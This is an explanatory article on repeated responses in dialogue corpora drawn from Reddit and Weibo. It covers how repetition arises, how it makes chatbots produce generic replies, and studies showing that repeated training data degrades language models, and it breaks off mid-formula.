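# Repeated responses in dialogue corpora drawn from social media: why they harm language models, and how they are deduplicated and capped

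## Where do dialogue corpora come from, and why do they hold so many repeated responses?

A dialogue corpus is a large collection of conversations used to train a chatbot. The corpora behind many chatbots of 2019 to 2022 consist mostly of posts and comments copied from public websites. Two of the main sources are Reddit, an American discussion site, and Weibo, a Chinese service similar to Twitter. Text from these sites is very repetitive, because thousands of people may answer a popular post in nearly the same words, and a few stock phrases turn up under posts on every subject. Developers therefore delete duplicates (deduplication) or limit how many responses they keep for each post. In *EVA2.0*, Gu, Wen and colleagues (2022) kept at most 1,000 responses per post when they prepared the training data for a Chinese chatbot, because the many responses to a single Weibo post tend to be "very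 similar in format".

Developers turned to comment sections because real conversations are expensive to collect. PERSONA-CHAT, a well-known dataset written by crowd workers, contains 10,981 dialogues. The Weibo corpus in *Pchatbot* (Qian, Li and colleagues, 2021) contains 139 million pairs of a post and a response, all drawn from a single year of posts. But unlike in a conversation, where one person answers, anyone may respond to a public post, and few people read all the other comments before adding their own.

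### What a dialogue model learns to predict

A language model assigns probabilities to the next token of a text, where a token is a word or a fragment of one. To build a dialogue model, developers train a language model on pairs, each made up of a context (one or more messages) and the response somebody wrote to it. Given the context, the model assigns a probability to every possible first token of the response. It then receives the actual first token and assigns probabilities for the second, and so on to the end. Training adjusts the model's parameters to raise the probabilities of the tokens people wrote.

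The score that training tries to lower is the cross-entropy loss. For a context c and a response r of T tokens, Bao, He and colleagues (2020), in *PLATO-2*, write it, in essence, as

loss = − [ log p(r₁ | c) + log p(r₂ | c, r₁) + … + log p(r_T | c, r₁, …, r_T₋₁) ]

where p(r₂ | c, r₁) is the probability that the model gives to the true second token once it has the context and the first token. With natural logarithms, a token to which the model gave probability 0.5 adds 0.69 to the loss, and a token to which it gave 0.01 adds 4.6. Researchers usually report the average per token on text that they kept out of training, which is the held-out loss. Some report its exponential instead, the perplexity. Meena, a chatbot that Adiwardana, Luong and colleagues (2020), in *Towards a Human-like Open-Domain Chatbot*, built at Google, reached a perplexity of 10.2. That corresponds to a loss of about 2.3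 per token, and it means that the model was on average about as uncertain as someone choosing evenly among ten tokens.

Training lowers the sum of this loss over the whole corpus, so a pair that occurs 500 times is counted 500 times. Repeated passes over the corpus multiply these counts. Meena's training made 164 passes over its 61 billion tokens, so a response with ten copies in that corpus came up 1,640 times.

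### From message trees to training pairs

On most of these sites, people can reply to posts and to other replies, so the messages form a tree. Suppose a football club posts "We won the cup!" Ana comments "Congratulations!" and Ben comments "Congratulations!!" Chen asks "Who scored?" and gets two replies, "Li, in the last minute" from Dina and "Li did, from a corner" from Eli. Fay replies to Dina, "I was there, it was deafening." The club's post is the root, and the comments by Ana, Ben, Eli and Fay are leaves because nobody replied to them.

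Bao and colleagues make one training pair for each comment. The comment is the response, and all the messages before it on the path from the root are the context. The football tree yields six pairs, and Chen's question is the response in one of them. Adiwardana and colleagues describe much the same procedure for Meena, with at most seven earlier messages as context.

Other builders take whole paths from the root to a leaf. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *DIALOGPT*, did this for a Microsoft chatbot trained on Reddit comments from 2005 to 2017. The football tree has four such paths: club–Ana, club–Ben, club–Chen–Eli and club–Chen–Dina–Fay. Chen's question lies on two of them. Whether it also counts twice in training depends on which messages the developers score. For a path of K messages T₁ to T_K, Zhang and colleagues maximise

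p(T_K, …, T₂ | T₁) = p(T₂ | T₁) × p(T₃ | T₁, T₂) × … × p(T_K | T₁, …, T_K₋₁)

so every message after the root is a response that the model must predict. Chen's question is therefore a training target twice in each pass. A comment with 500 leaves below it lies on 500 paths and is a target up to 500 times, always after the same context. The two smaller versions of DialoGPT trained for up to five passes, which would bring the total to 2,500 for a sentence that one person typed once. The root escapes this, since it only ever serves as context.

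Five hundred copies is the maximum, and the actual number is lower because Zhang and colleagues discarded paths for several reasons, including a combined length of more than 200 words. The data that Microsoft released with the model also give each message a weight of 0 or 1. According to a user in a GitHub discussion, the model does not train on messages with a weight of 0. If many early comments have that weight, the model trains on even fewer copies.

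Two Chinese corpora show how much it matters which messages a model is trained to produce. In *A Large-Scale Chinese Short-Text Conversation Dataset*, Wang, Ke and colleagues (2020) split Weibo threads into root-to-leaf paths and trained on every message from the second onwards, as DialoGPT does. In *EVA*, the predecessor of EVA2.0, Zhou, Ke and colleagues (2021) split threads the same way but trained the model to produce only the last message of each path. In their corpus, WDC-Dialogue, an early comment with 500 leaves below it appears 500 times as context and never as a response.

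| Builders | Corpus | Published size | Messages that serve as responses | Times a comment with 500 leaves below it is a response, per pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adiwardana and colleagues | Meena, public social media | 867 million pairs | each comment, with up to 7 earlier messages | 1 |
| Bao and colleagues | PLATO-2, Reddit | 684 million samples | each comment | 1 |
| Bao and colleagues | PLATO-2, Chinese social media | 1.2 billion samples | each comment | 1 |
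| Zhang and colleagues | DialoGPT, Reddit | 147 million instances | every message after the root, on every path | up to 500 |
| Wang and colleagues | LCCC-base, Weibo | 79 million sessions raw, 6.8 million cleaned | every message after the root, on every path | up to 500 |
| Zhou and colleagues | WDC-Dialogue, Chinese social media | 1.4 billion sessions | last message of each path | 0 |

The sizes in the table use different units. The football tree would add six samples to PLATO-2 but only four instances to DialoGPT, and longer chains of replies would widen the gap. The thread used for the last column is also unusual. In WDC-Dialogue the average session has 2.1 messages, so most sessions are a post and one reply. Zhou and colleagues explain that many forum pages do not show who answered whom, so the trees they could rebuild from comments were shallow. About two thirds of the 79 million raw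 sessions that Wang and colleagues collected also have a single reply. In shallow trees, cutting trees into paths duplicates few comments, so most of the repetition must come from what people and programs wrote.

### Four kinds of repetition

Cutting the paths creates the copies of Chen's question. Unlike all other repetition, these copies come from a message that exists only once on the site, so a developer who counts duplicate messages before cutting the paths will not find them.

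A second kind of repetition is the same reply under many different posts. "Me too", "thanks" and "I don't know" fit almost any post, and people use them often. Researchers call these generic responses, and they strongly affect what a chatbot later says. Wang and colleagues give a Chinese "me too, me too" as a typical case. Zhang and colleagues roughly estimated the amount by looking for responses in which 90% of the three-word sequences had occurred more than 1,000 times in the data. Such responses made up about 1% of the data. This method measures common phrasing rather than duplication, so it would count a short original remark made of common phrases but miss a rare joke that 300 people copied.

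Automated accounts add to this kind of repetition, since a program that greets newcomers or reminds them of the rules posts the same text in thousands of threads. Several corpus builders tried to exclude such accounts. Adiwardana and colleagues dropped every author with "bot" in the username. Wang and colleagues started their collection from people who comment on news posts, reasoning that bots seldom comment on daily news.

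A viral post draws many responses to the same context, and these often repeat one another. When a singer announces a wedding, tens of thousands of people may send the same good wishes. A fan club may agree on a slogan and post it in bulk, and users may repeat a popular joke from the top of the thread further down. Qian and colleagues observe that duplicate responses under one Weibo post usually come from different users, so a rule against one person posting twice would not remove most of them.

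A single Weibo post can attract hundreds of responses. STC, an older Weibo collection, has 219,905 posts and 4.3 million responses, or about 20 per post. Pchatbot's Weibo part has 5.3 million posts, with an average of 26.2 responses and a maximum of 525. Both Pchatbot figures are probably lower than the true figures on Weibo, because Qian and colleagues collected data only from the histories of about 23 million randomly chosen users, removed very short messages, and thinned out repeated responses before counting. They kept 139 million of 341 million raw pairs but do not report how many of the discarded pairs were duplicates. Since no post in the cleaned corpus has more than 525 responses, a limit of 1,000 per post, like the one in EVA2.0, would remove nothing from it.

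The same researchers also collected a dataset from Chinese legal advice forums, where the average question has 2.95 responses and the maximum is 120. The difference comes from who answers. On the legal forums, 5.2 million people asked questions and about 204,000 replied, mostly lawyers, who have to address the question. In the Weibo data, 772,000 people posted and 23.4 million replied, roughly thirty repliers for every poster, and a reply can be as short as two words.

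Slogans and fan campaigns are harder to quantify because the corpus builders give no figures for them. The closest measurement is from Gu and colleagues, who found that 7.0% of the dialogues in WDC-Dialogue involve Chinese stars. That figure measures subject matter, so it can include fans' original messages as well as repeated ones.

A post can have many good responses, and a corpus that holds several of them can teach a model that variety. Qian and colleagues present their 26 responses per post as an advantage for this reason, but having many responses to a post becomes a problem when they all give the same answer.

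The remaining kind of repetition occurs within a single pair, when the response copies or quotes the message it answers. For example, someone posts "I can't sleep" and a friend replies "I can't sleep". On Reddit, people often paste a sentence from the parent comment above their own reply. Adiwardana and colleagues found enough of this that they stripped quoted parent text from messages and deleted messages that overlapped heavily with their parent. Weibo automatically inserts "Reply @nickname:" or "//@nickname:" into the text when a user comments on or reposts a message, so otherwise unrelated responses share a string. When a response copies its message, training on the pair rewards a model for echoing the context, but a count of repeated messages can miss the pair because the copied sentence may appear nowhere else in the corpus.

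### Exact, near- and semantic duplicates

How much repetition a corpus contains depends on what counts as a repeat. Take the reply "Happy birthday, have a great year!"

An exact duplicate of a response matches it character for character after the developer's declared clean-up. The choice of clean-up can strongly affect which replies count as duplicates. Qian and colleagues shorten any run of a repeated Chinese character to two, so a laugh written with five characters becomes a laugh written with two. Replies that differed only in the length of the laugh then become exact duplicates. In the football tree, Ana's and Ben's comments are exact duplicates only if the developer ignores punctuation.

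"Happy birthday and have a really great year!" is a near-duplicate because it differs from the original by only a few words or characters. How much difference to allow is a choice, and it is harder to make for short texts, where changing one word can reverse the meaning, as in "I love it" and "I hate it."

"Many happy returns, I hope the next twelve months treat you well" is a semantic duplicate because it expresses the same wish as the original in almost entirely different words. A Chinese translation would also be a semantic duplicate. A program that compares strings will not match either one to the original.

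Developers also have to choose what to compare. Comparing whole pairs of context and response finds the copies that come from cutting by path, because those repeat the context too, but it misses "me too" under ten thousand different posts, where each pair is unique. Comparing responses alone finds every "me too", but it cannot distinguish a phrase that people use everywhere from one that many people repeated under a single post.

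## How do repeated responses change what a dialogue model says?

Because every copy of a pair counts in the loss, a repeated reply pulls harder on the model than a unique one. Suppose a context c has N replies in the corpus, and reply r occurs n_r times among them. The context then contributes

loss(c) = − Σ n_r log p(r | c)

where the sum runs over the different replies. The probabilities must add up to 1, so a model can raise one only by lowering others. Moving a tiny amount ε of probability from reply b to reply a lowers the loss by about

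ε × [ n_a / p(a | c) − n_b / p(b | c) ]

Such moves keep lowering the loss until the two fractions are equal. At the lowest possible loss, the fraction is therefore the same for every reply, so the model gives each reply a probability equal to its share of the data: p(r | c) = n_r / N.

If a wedding announcement gets 1,000 replies, of which 400 are "Congratulations" and the other 600 are all different, the ideal model gives "Congratulations" a probability of 0.4 and each of the others 0.001. Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, measure diversity by the chance that two independent replies to the same prompt are identical. Here that chance is 0.4² + 600 × 0.001² ≈ 0.16, the same as if about six replies were equally likely. If the data had only one copy of "Congratulations", all 601 replies would be equally likely.

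The reply a user sees also depends on decoding, the procedure that turns probabilities into a reply. Sampling draws at random according to the probabilities, so "Congratulations" comes up 40% of the time. Many systems first lower a setting called the temperature, which makes the most likely word even more likely. A temperature of 0.5 squares the probabilities and rescales them to add up to 1. If the 600 other replies all begin with different words, "Congratulations" then comes up 99.6% of the time.

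Greedy decoding takes the most probable token at each step. In the same case, it outputs "Congratulations" every time. But if 450 of the other replies begin with "I", greedy decoding starts with "I" (0.45 against 0.4) and produces a reply that one person wrote. Beam search keeps several partial replies and compares their total probability, so it still finds "Congratulations". A more thorough search can therefore make a chatbot duller. In *A Diversity-Promoting Objective Function for Neural Conversation Models*, Li, Galley and colleagues (2015) saw this with a model trained on Twitter, whose greedy output had 38% more distinct word pairs, relative to the amount of text, than its beam-search output.

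### One post against all the others

A second distortion is that posts with more responses have more weight in training. If one viral post accounts for 50,000 of a corpus's 1,000,000 post-response pairs, 5% of the terms in the loss come from that post, even if no two of its responses are alike. At Pchatbot's average of 26 responses per post, that is as much weight as about 1,900 ordinary posts.

A model with unlimited capacity and training would not have this problem, because the best probabilities for one context do not depend on how many pairs another context has. Real models use the same parameters for every context and are trained with a limited number of updates. A twentieth of the training then goes to one message that the chatbot may never receive again, and the post's subject and tone may affect its replies to other messages.

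The two distortions need different remedies. Suppose 20,000 of the 50,000 replies are "Congratulations" and the rest are all different. Capping the post at 1,000 randomly chosen replies cuts its share of the corpus from 5% to about 0.1%, but about 40% of the replies kept are still "Congratulations". Deleting duplicates within the post leaves one "Congratulations" among 30,001 replies, but the post still supplies 3% of the corpus.

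### One-to-many and many-to-one

An open-ended message such as "What did you do today?" has many valid replies, and a generic response such as "I don't know" fits many messages. Csaky, Purgai and Recski (2019) call these the one-to-many and many-to-one problems in *Improving Neural Conversational Models with Entropy-Based Data Filtering*.

One question can have many specific answers, which divide the probability between them. When Li, Galley and colleagues gave "what is your name" to a model trained on film subtitles, "I don't know" had an average log-probability of −0.91 per token, compared with −1.55 for "My name is Robert" and −1.58 for "My name is John". People have many different names, so no single name gets much probability, but people who dodge the question tend to use the same few words.

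Wu, Jiang and colleagues (2018) apply the argument to single words in *Why Do Neural Response Generation Models Prefer Universal Replies?*. In their example, replies to a remark about the film *Metropolis* share words like "I" and "film", but only one contains "director", so a model trained on all the replies favours the shared words. Their derivation assumes that the words in a reply are independent of one another, so it only roughly explains this tendency and can't show how strong it is.

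Many-to-one cases, where many messages share a reply, matter because a model seldom sees the same context twice. In DailyDialog, a dataset of everyday English conversations, Csaky and colleagues count about 72,000 different messages that receive a reply, 60,000 of which occur with only one. For most messages, then, a model has to rely on replies to similar ones. If 1,000 questions have ten replies each, nine specific to the question and the tenth always "No idea", then "No idea" makes up 10% of the replies to each question, the same as every other reply. Across all the questions it still makes up 10%, while each specific reply makes up 0.01%. If the model can tell only that a new message is a question, "No idea" is a thousand times more probable than any other reply.

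### What early studies of dull chatbots measured

In the subtitle corpus that Li, Galley and colleagues used, 0.45% of sentences contain "I don't know". Four stock replies, including "I don't know" and "Oh my god", made up 32% of their standard model's output. The figures are not strictly comparable, since the first covers one phrase and the second covers four complete replies, but the gap is far too large for the output to be a fair sample of the training data. One obvious possible cause is beam search, which the researchers ran with a beam of 200 partial replies.

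Wei, Lu and colleagues (2017), in *Why Do Neural Dialog Systems Generate Short and Meaningless Replies?*, tested the one-to-many explanation on machine translation, where each sentence has few correct outputs. They shuffled some or all of the German sentences in 5.8 million English–German pairs, so that an English sentence no longer determined its German partner. Without shuffling, the system's translations were 98.9% as long as the human ones. With all the German sentences shuffled, they were 74.0% as long, and word entropy, a measure of how varied the vocabulary is, fell from 9.98 to 4.46. The same kind of model trained on film dialogue produced replies 81.3% as long as the human ones.

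Shuffling adds no copies of any sentence, so a model can become dull without any increase in repetition. But most of the damage came only when more than 75% of the pairs were shuffled. At 75%, length was still 92.6% and entropy 9.39. Film dialogue gave shorter output than that, even though its replies do depend on the previous line, so loosely related replies probably do not explain all of the dullness.

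*Why are Sequence-to-Sequence Models So Dull?* (Jiang and de Rijke, 2018) lists three competing explanations that researchers had proposed for dull replies: the model has too little built-in randomness, the training objective is unsuitable, and the message has too little influence on the reply. It adds a fourth, over-confidence, in which the model's top choice becomes more probable with each token, so an early bland word leads to more bland words. Its evidence is the output for a single message. A follow-up, *Improving Neural Response Diversity with Frequency-Aware Cross-Entropy Loss* (2019), traces the over-confidence to the data, since training favours the most frequent tokens.

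### Evidence from newer language models

Most of the relevant research from 2023 to 2026 was on general language models. Some of it is about loops, where a model repeats itself within one text. In *Repetition In Repetition Out*, Li, Lan and colleagues (2023) divided each of five datasets into six parts by how many of the two-word sequences in each text were repeats, then trained a GPT-2 model on each part. Models trained on more repetitive text produced more repetitive output, and greedy decoding amplified the repetition more than tenfold. This is relevant to replies that quote their own context, but the study did not test what happens when the same reply recurs across thousands of pairs.

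Loops also have causes other than training data. *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (2025) reports that looping eased as models grew and their tuning data improved, then returned with models that reason at length before answering. Vera Zúñiga (2026), in *What a Cross-Model Fixed-Point Census Can and Cannot Arbitrate About Repetition*, compared model families trained on the same corpus. He started each run with two random tokens and repeatedly took the most probable next token given the last two. Pythia models of 160 and 410 million parameters got stuck on one token in over 40% of runs, while models of similar size from other families did so in about 5% or fewer. A Pythia model trained on a deduplicated copy of the corpus got stuck almost as often as the original (43% against 46%). The test involves no real conversation, but it indicates that two models can learn different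 habits from the same text.

An experiment on metaphors comes closer to the question of repeated replies. Fortier, Chen and West (2026), in *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on just under 1,000 examples of prompts and answers, and tested how adding a few metaphors changed its output. When they added one example of an image the model already favoured, that image appeared in 48 to 92% of its metaphors, depending on the topic. One example of "Time is a sandwich" had no such effect, but five to seven copies were enough for the model to start using it. Copies therefore shift the output of a modern model, and far fewer are needed when they agree with what it learned earlier. An image's frequency in the earlier training text did not by itself predict whether the model would favour it, although the researchers call that analysis preliminary.

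Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, come close to testing whether models give each answer as often as it appears in their training data. They trained models on survey answers in which one group's opinion made up from 0 to 100% of the examples. When the models answered directly, they sided with the majority more often than its share of the data would predict. The pattern remained when the researchers used the models' full probabilities instead of the top answer, so decoding alone cannot explain it.

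Skobelev and colleagues prove that when a model's loss is near the lowest possible, its probability of coinciding replies is close to that in the data. These probabilities differ by at most the square root of the excess loss. In the wedding example, an excess of 0.01 per reply would keep the model's probability between 0.06 and 0.26. The two results are compatible because a trained model's loss may remain well above the minimum. They suggest treating a repeated reply's share of the data as the target of training, which an actual model may overshoot.

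### Is a model that repeats common replies faithful to its data?

One could object that none of this is a fault, because if 40% of people write "Congratulations", a model that writes it 40% of the time has learned how people write.

For some purposes that is correct. A researcher who wants to predict the comments under a new post needs the repetition, because deleting it would make the forecast worse. Simulated surveys need it too, because they are meant to reproduce the spread of people's answers. Before fine-tuning, three of the four models that Skobelev and colleagues tested gave coinciding answers 1.6 to 2.9 times as often as real respondents. Fine-tuning on enough survey responses brought all four close to the human level. Even for these purposes, the right weight for a viral post depends on what the model is meant to imitate. The post should count for 5% if that is a random comment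 on the site, and far less if it is the comments under a random post.

Greedy decoding and beam search can turn a 40% share into 100%, so the objection does not cover them. It is also weak for a chatbot that samples responses at the rates found in the data. The 400 people who wrote "Congratulations" each wrote it once, as part of a crowd, and none of them had to keep the conversation going, whereas a chatbot has to reply to every message alone. Li, Galley and colleagues make a similar point about "I don't know", which passes unnoticed now and then but makes a speaker who always says it seem uncooperative. The counts also depend on who posts, so if a fan club pastes a slogan 400 times, a model that matches the data learns the fan club's habits.

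### How far decoding can repair the problem

Plain sampling removes the exaggeration caused by greedy decoding and beam search, but the model still produces "Congratulations" 40% of the time. Raising the temperature to 2 would cut that to about 3% in the ideal model. In a real model, it would also make thousands of nonsensical tokens more likely.

Li, Galley and colleagues proposed a more selective method, maximum mutual information (MMI). It scores a reply by

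log p(r | c) − λ log p(r)

where p(r) is the reply's probability regardless of context and λ sets the size of the penalty. Put the wedding post into a corpus of 1,000,000 pairs in which "Congratulations" occurs 10,000 times. With λ = 1, ranking by this score is the same as ranking by p(r | c) / p(r). "Congratulations" gets 0.4 / 0.01 = 40, and a reply that occurs once in the corpus gets 0.001 / 0.000001 = 1,000, so the specific reply wins. But now replace "Congratulations" with a fan slogan that occurs 400 times under this post and nowhere else. It gets 0.4 / 0.0004 = 1,000, a tie with the unique replies, and with any λ below 1 it beats them. MMI works against replies that are common everywhere and does little about a reply that many people repeated in one place.

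Its results are mixed. On Twitter, a version that reranks a list of finished candidates raised the number of distinct word pairs per generated word from 0.107 to 0.270. Human judges preferred its replies to those of the standard model, although Li, Galley and colleagues had told the judges to favour specific replies. In *Towards Less Generic Responses in Neural Conversation Models* (2018), Liu, Bi and colleagues tried the same version on Chinese social media and counted stock replies to 100,000 messages. They also tried diverse decoding, a beam search modified to produce more varied candidates.

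| Stock reply | Standard beam search | MMI | Diverse decoding |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I don't know, either" | 3,296 | 4,404 | 941 |
| "I want to know, too" | 3,211 | 13,764 | 795 |
| "I think so" | 883 | 632 | 1,505 |
| "I want to ask, too" | 515 | 51 | 441 |

In the Chinese study, reranking candidate replies by maximum mutual information (MMI) made one stock reply more than four times as common. This is probably because reranking can only choose among the candidates that the search found. The study's standard model searched with five partial replies, whereas Li, Galley and colleagues used 200. Diverse decoding did better than MMI. It raised the share of replies that annotators found acceptable from 42% to 49%, but made replies somewhat less fluent.

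In Wu and colleagues' tests, MMI raised the share of informative replies only from 27.0% to 28.2%, while a change to the training loss raised it to 36.4%. They conclude that the main problem is what the model learns. Penalties on repeated tokens, another common setting, target loops within a text, and *Don't Repeat Yourself* (2026) notes that strong penalties harm fluency and formatting. When a twentieth of a model's training goes to one viral post, no decoding rule can supply what the model failed to learn about other messages.

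## Why does exact repetition make language models worse at text they have not seen?

Repeated text in the training data makes a model repeat that text, and it can also raise the held-out loss, which means the model gets worse at predicting unrelated passages it has not seen. The evidence comes from general language models trained on web pages, books and code rather than dialogue.

### The first controlled study

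In *Scaling Laws and Interpretability of Learning from Repeated Data*, Hernandez, Brown and colleagues (2022) at the AI company Anthropic trained models of up to about a billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each. In the main experiments, 90% of the tokens came from text the model saw once, and 10% came from a small pool of text it saw many times. The researchers kept the 10% share fixed and varied the size of the pool. The model would see a pool holding 1% of the total tokens 10 times, and a pool holding 0.01% 1,000 times. The researchers tested the models on separate text that contained none of the repeated passages.

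The harm was greatest between these extremes. A model with 800 million parameters did worst when 0.1% of the data, or 100 million tokens, was repeated about 100 times. Its held-out loss was nearly as high as that of a model with 340 million parameters trained without repeats. Hernandez and colleagues point out that leaving out the repeated text, which made up 10% of the training tokens, would have raised the loss far less, so the copies did harm beyond taking the place of fresh text.

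The range of repeat counts that did harm depended on the size of the model. With 1,220 repeats, models of 10 to 100 million parameters performed like models 0.55 times their size, while a model with a billion parameters performed like one 0.8 times its size. With 122 repeats, the smaller models lost little performance, and the damage was greatest in models of about a billion parameters.

The worst results also coincided with the loss on the repeated text approaching zero during training, which means the model had memorised that text and could predict it almost perfectly. When 90% of all tokens were repeats, the held-out loss of some models fell at first, then rose for a long stretch, then fell again. Developers can therefore track the loss on frequently repeated text as a warning sign.

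Hernandez and colleagues offer an informal explanation based on what training rewards. A model with 800 million parameters has a loss of about 2.0 per token, and one with 400 million has about 2.2. Suppose the larger model memorises the repeated tenth of its data, which brings the loss there to zero, but becomes as bad as the smaller model at everything else. Its average training loss is then

0.9 × 2.2 + 0.1 × 0 = 1.98

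which is slightly better than 2.0. Training would therefore favour the memorising model even though it is much worse on new text. A large pool that comes round twice escapes this problem because the model cannot memorise it, and a tiny pool escapes it because memorising it takes little of the model's capacity. The sum shows that the exchange would pay, but it does not show that memorising 100 million tokens really uses up half of such a model.

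### Damage to copying

The repeated text hurt the models' ability to copy from earlier text much more than their other abilities. Language models contain attention heads, components that pass information from earlier tokens to the current position. An induction head is an attention head that continues a pattern by copying. If the token "Pot" was followed by "ters" earlier in a text, the head raises the probability of "ters" when "Pot" appears again. *Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026) gives some evidence that the purpose of these heads is copying. In one test, models with 1.7 billion parameters and a dedicated copying component developed 4 induction heads outside that component, compared with 13 to 15 in ordinary models.

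Copying of this kind works on any text, including names and numbers the model has never seen. Hernandez and colleagues tested it by giving models the opening paragraph of *Harry Potter* 11 times in a row, which should make the later copies easy to predict. When only 3% of training tokens were repeats, at the most harmful repeat count, several models did as badly on this test as models a third of their size. On ordinary held-out text, the same repetition hurt them no more than a 15% reduction in size would.

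The researchers also measured how strongly attention heads attended to the correct earlier position in a repeated sequence of random tokens. Training on repeated data lowered this score by as much, on average, as making the model 32% smaller, though another passage of the paper puts the reduction at half. The effect is easiest to see in a very small one-layer model, which copies by a simpler mechanism. At the last three appearances of "Potters" in a test paragraph, the model trained on unique text gave "ters" a probability above 97% after "Pot", while the model trained with repeats gave it less than 4%.

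How repetition causes this damage is less clear. Hernandez and colleagues checked whether the induction head in a two-layer model had become less active or whether other heads were interfering with it, and found no clear evidence of either. However, *The emergence of sparse attention* (2025) reports that in a simplified learning task, repeating examples helped a model learn sooner which tokens to attend to, though the advantage was temporary.

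A chatbot needs to copy whenever it repeats a user's name, an order number or the title of a film. If it copies badly, it can make less use of the context and will probably fall back more often on replies that fit any context. That would link the damage from repetition to the dull replies that researchers have seen, but none of these studies tested it. Models can also use context in other ways. In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) found that some heads copy single tokens, while others copy whole words and their meanings. When they switched off the single-token heads, models paraphrased text that they would otherwise have copied exactly.

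Many developers train a model on general text and then fine-tune it on dialogue, so it matters whether fine-tuning repairs the damage from repetition. Hernandez and colleagues took an 800-million-parameter model that repeated text had degraded to the level of a model a tenth its size, and fine-tuned it on computer code without repeats. It recovered much of the loss, but still performed like a model 1.6 times smaller than one trained on the code from scratch.

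### The worst repeat count for each model size

Hernandez and colleagues trained every model on 100 billion tokens, so their small models had far more training for their size than the large ones. Chudnovsky, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) scaled the amount of training to the size of the model in *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models*. Their standard amount was 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule for getting the lowest loss out of a given amount of computing, and they also tried amounts from a quarter to four times the standard. Their six models had 34 to 344 million parameters and were trained on educational web pages that had already been deduplicated. The repeated-token fraction was always 10%, and the repeats were whole documents copied word for word, so the results do not cover reworded copies.

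For the largest model, the figures work out as follows. Twenty tokens for each of 344 million parameters make 6.9 billion tokens in all, and a tenth of that is 690 million repeated tokens. The loss was highest when each repeated document appeared about 155 times, and the pool then contained

690 million ÷ 155 ≈ 4.5 million tokens

The same 690 million tokens could also be 69 million tokens repeated 10 times or 230,000 tokens repeated 3,000 times. Repetition towards either extreme generally did less harm than repetition in between, although in some series the loss fell only a little beyond the peak. The smallest model, with 34 million parameters, did worst when about 49,000 tokens were repeated about 1,400 times.

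Across all six sizes, the worst repeat count roughly followed

R = 2.31 × 10¹⁰ × N^−0.96

where N is the number of parameters. Doubling the size of a model nearly halves the number of repeats that hurts it most. How long a model trained made little difference. For a model with a billion parameters the formula gives about 53 repeats, and for one with 62 billion it gives a single appearance, which is no repetition at all. It must therefore break down somewhere before that size, and Chudnovsky and colleagues treat it as a trend within the range they tested.

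### How much computing the repeats waste

At the worst repeat counts, the held-out loss was between 1.0% and 4.2% higher than without repeats. That sounds minor, but loss falls so slowly with more training that a small difference can stand for a lot of computing. Chudnovsky and colleagues therefore asked how much computing a model would need to reach the same loss without any repeats. They fitted a curve to six runs without repetition:

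L(C) = 2.365 + 6.647 × 10⁵ × C^−0.317

Here L is the held-out loss and C is the number of arithmetic operations in training, which is about six times the number of parameters multiplied by the number of tokens. The compute-equivalent loss of a run is

1 − (computing that would reach the same loss without repeats ÷ computing actually used)

For the largest model, C is 6 × 344 million × 6.9 billion, or about 1.4 × 10¹⁹ operations. According to the curve, its loss without repeats would be about 2.93. With the worst repetition, its loss was about 3.01, which a model trained without repeats would reach with 67% of the computing. The compute-equivalent loss is therefore 0.33, meaning the repeats wasted a third of the computing. If the model had learned nothing from the repeated tokens but had not been harmed by them, only about a tenth would have been wasted.

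The waste was smaller in smaller models, at 0.19 for the two smallest and 0.26 for the second largest. These estimates are less certain than the existence of a peak, because a curve with three parameters is hard to estimate precisely from six runs, and the researchers trained each combination of settings only once.

### Why the harm peaks in the middle

The pool that most harmed the largest model contained one token for every 76 parameters. Memorising so little text should leave most of the model's capacity free, so a lack of capacity is not an obvious explanation. Chudnovsky and colleagues found the same kind of peak in linear regression, a far simpler method that predicts a number from a weighted sum of features, and the cause is easier to see there.

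Suppose a program learns to estimate the prices of flats from 100 recorded features. The view also affects the price, but nobody recorded it. Over thousands of different flats, the effects of good and bad views roughly cancel out. But if the data contain 100 copies of one flat with a sea view and a narrow balcony, the effect of the view is the same in every copy and doesn't cancel out, so the program attributes part of the price to the narrow balcony. It will then overprice other flats with narrow balconies.

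With r copies, an example has r times as much weight in the fit. The error that it brings in has r² times the variance, because every copy has the same unrecorded part, whereas r different examples would multiply the variance only by r. Chudnovsky and colleagues derive the expected error on new data as

σ² × [1 + tr( (C_u + r C_d)⁻¹ (C_u + r² C_d) (C_u + r C_d)⁻¹ )]

where σ² is the variance due to the unrecorded features, C_u and C_d are matrices that summarise the recorded features of the unique and the repeated examples, and tr adds up the contributions from the different directions in which examples can vary. The σ² on its own is an error that no program could avoid without the missing features. The rest is the cost of learning from limited data.

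The next table shows the formula's results for a training set of 10,000 rows with 100 recorded features. The values are approximate and are calculated as if the features were unrelated to one another.

| Training rows | Error above the unavoidable minimum |
|---|---|
| 10,000 different examples | 1.0% |
| 9,000 different examples, plus 500 examples twice each | 1.1% |
| 9,000 different examples, plus 10 examples 100 times each | 3.8% |
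| 9,000 different examples, plus 1 example 1,000 times | 1.9% |
| 9,000 different examples and nothing else | 1.1% |

Each extra copy pulls the fit closer to the repeated example, including its oddities, until the program reproduces it almost exactly and more copies change very little. Because the total number of repeated rows is fixed, repeating each example more often also means repeating fewer distinct examples. The harm therefore grows until the program has nearly memorised the examples, then shrinks because there are fewer of them. This fits what Hernandez and colleagues saw in language models, where the damage was worst just as the loss on the repeated text approached zero.

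In simulations by Chudnovsky and colleagues, programs with more recorded features did worst with larger repeated pools, as larger language models do. But the regression is only an analogy. It shows that a peak can arise without anything peculiar to language models, but it doesn't establish that the peak in language models has the same cause.

### What a second pass is worth

Developers also repeat text on purpose, by training on the whole corpus more than once. To measure what each additional pass adds, Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, trained models of 23 to 361 million parameters on web text for 1 to 16 passes and compared them with models of the same size that had seen only fresh text. A second pass was nearly as good as new data, with each repeated token worth between 0.87 and 1.02 fresh tokens.

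Later passes were worth less, especially when training was short. With 5 training tokens per parameter, repeated tokens were worth nothing on average by the eighth pass, or even did harm. With 300 tokens per parameter, they were still worth about 0.65 times as much as fresh ones.

Most of the cost of repetition followed a single quantity:

z = (R − 1) × N / U

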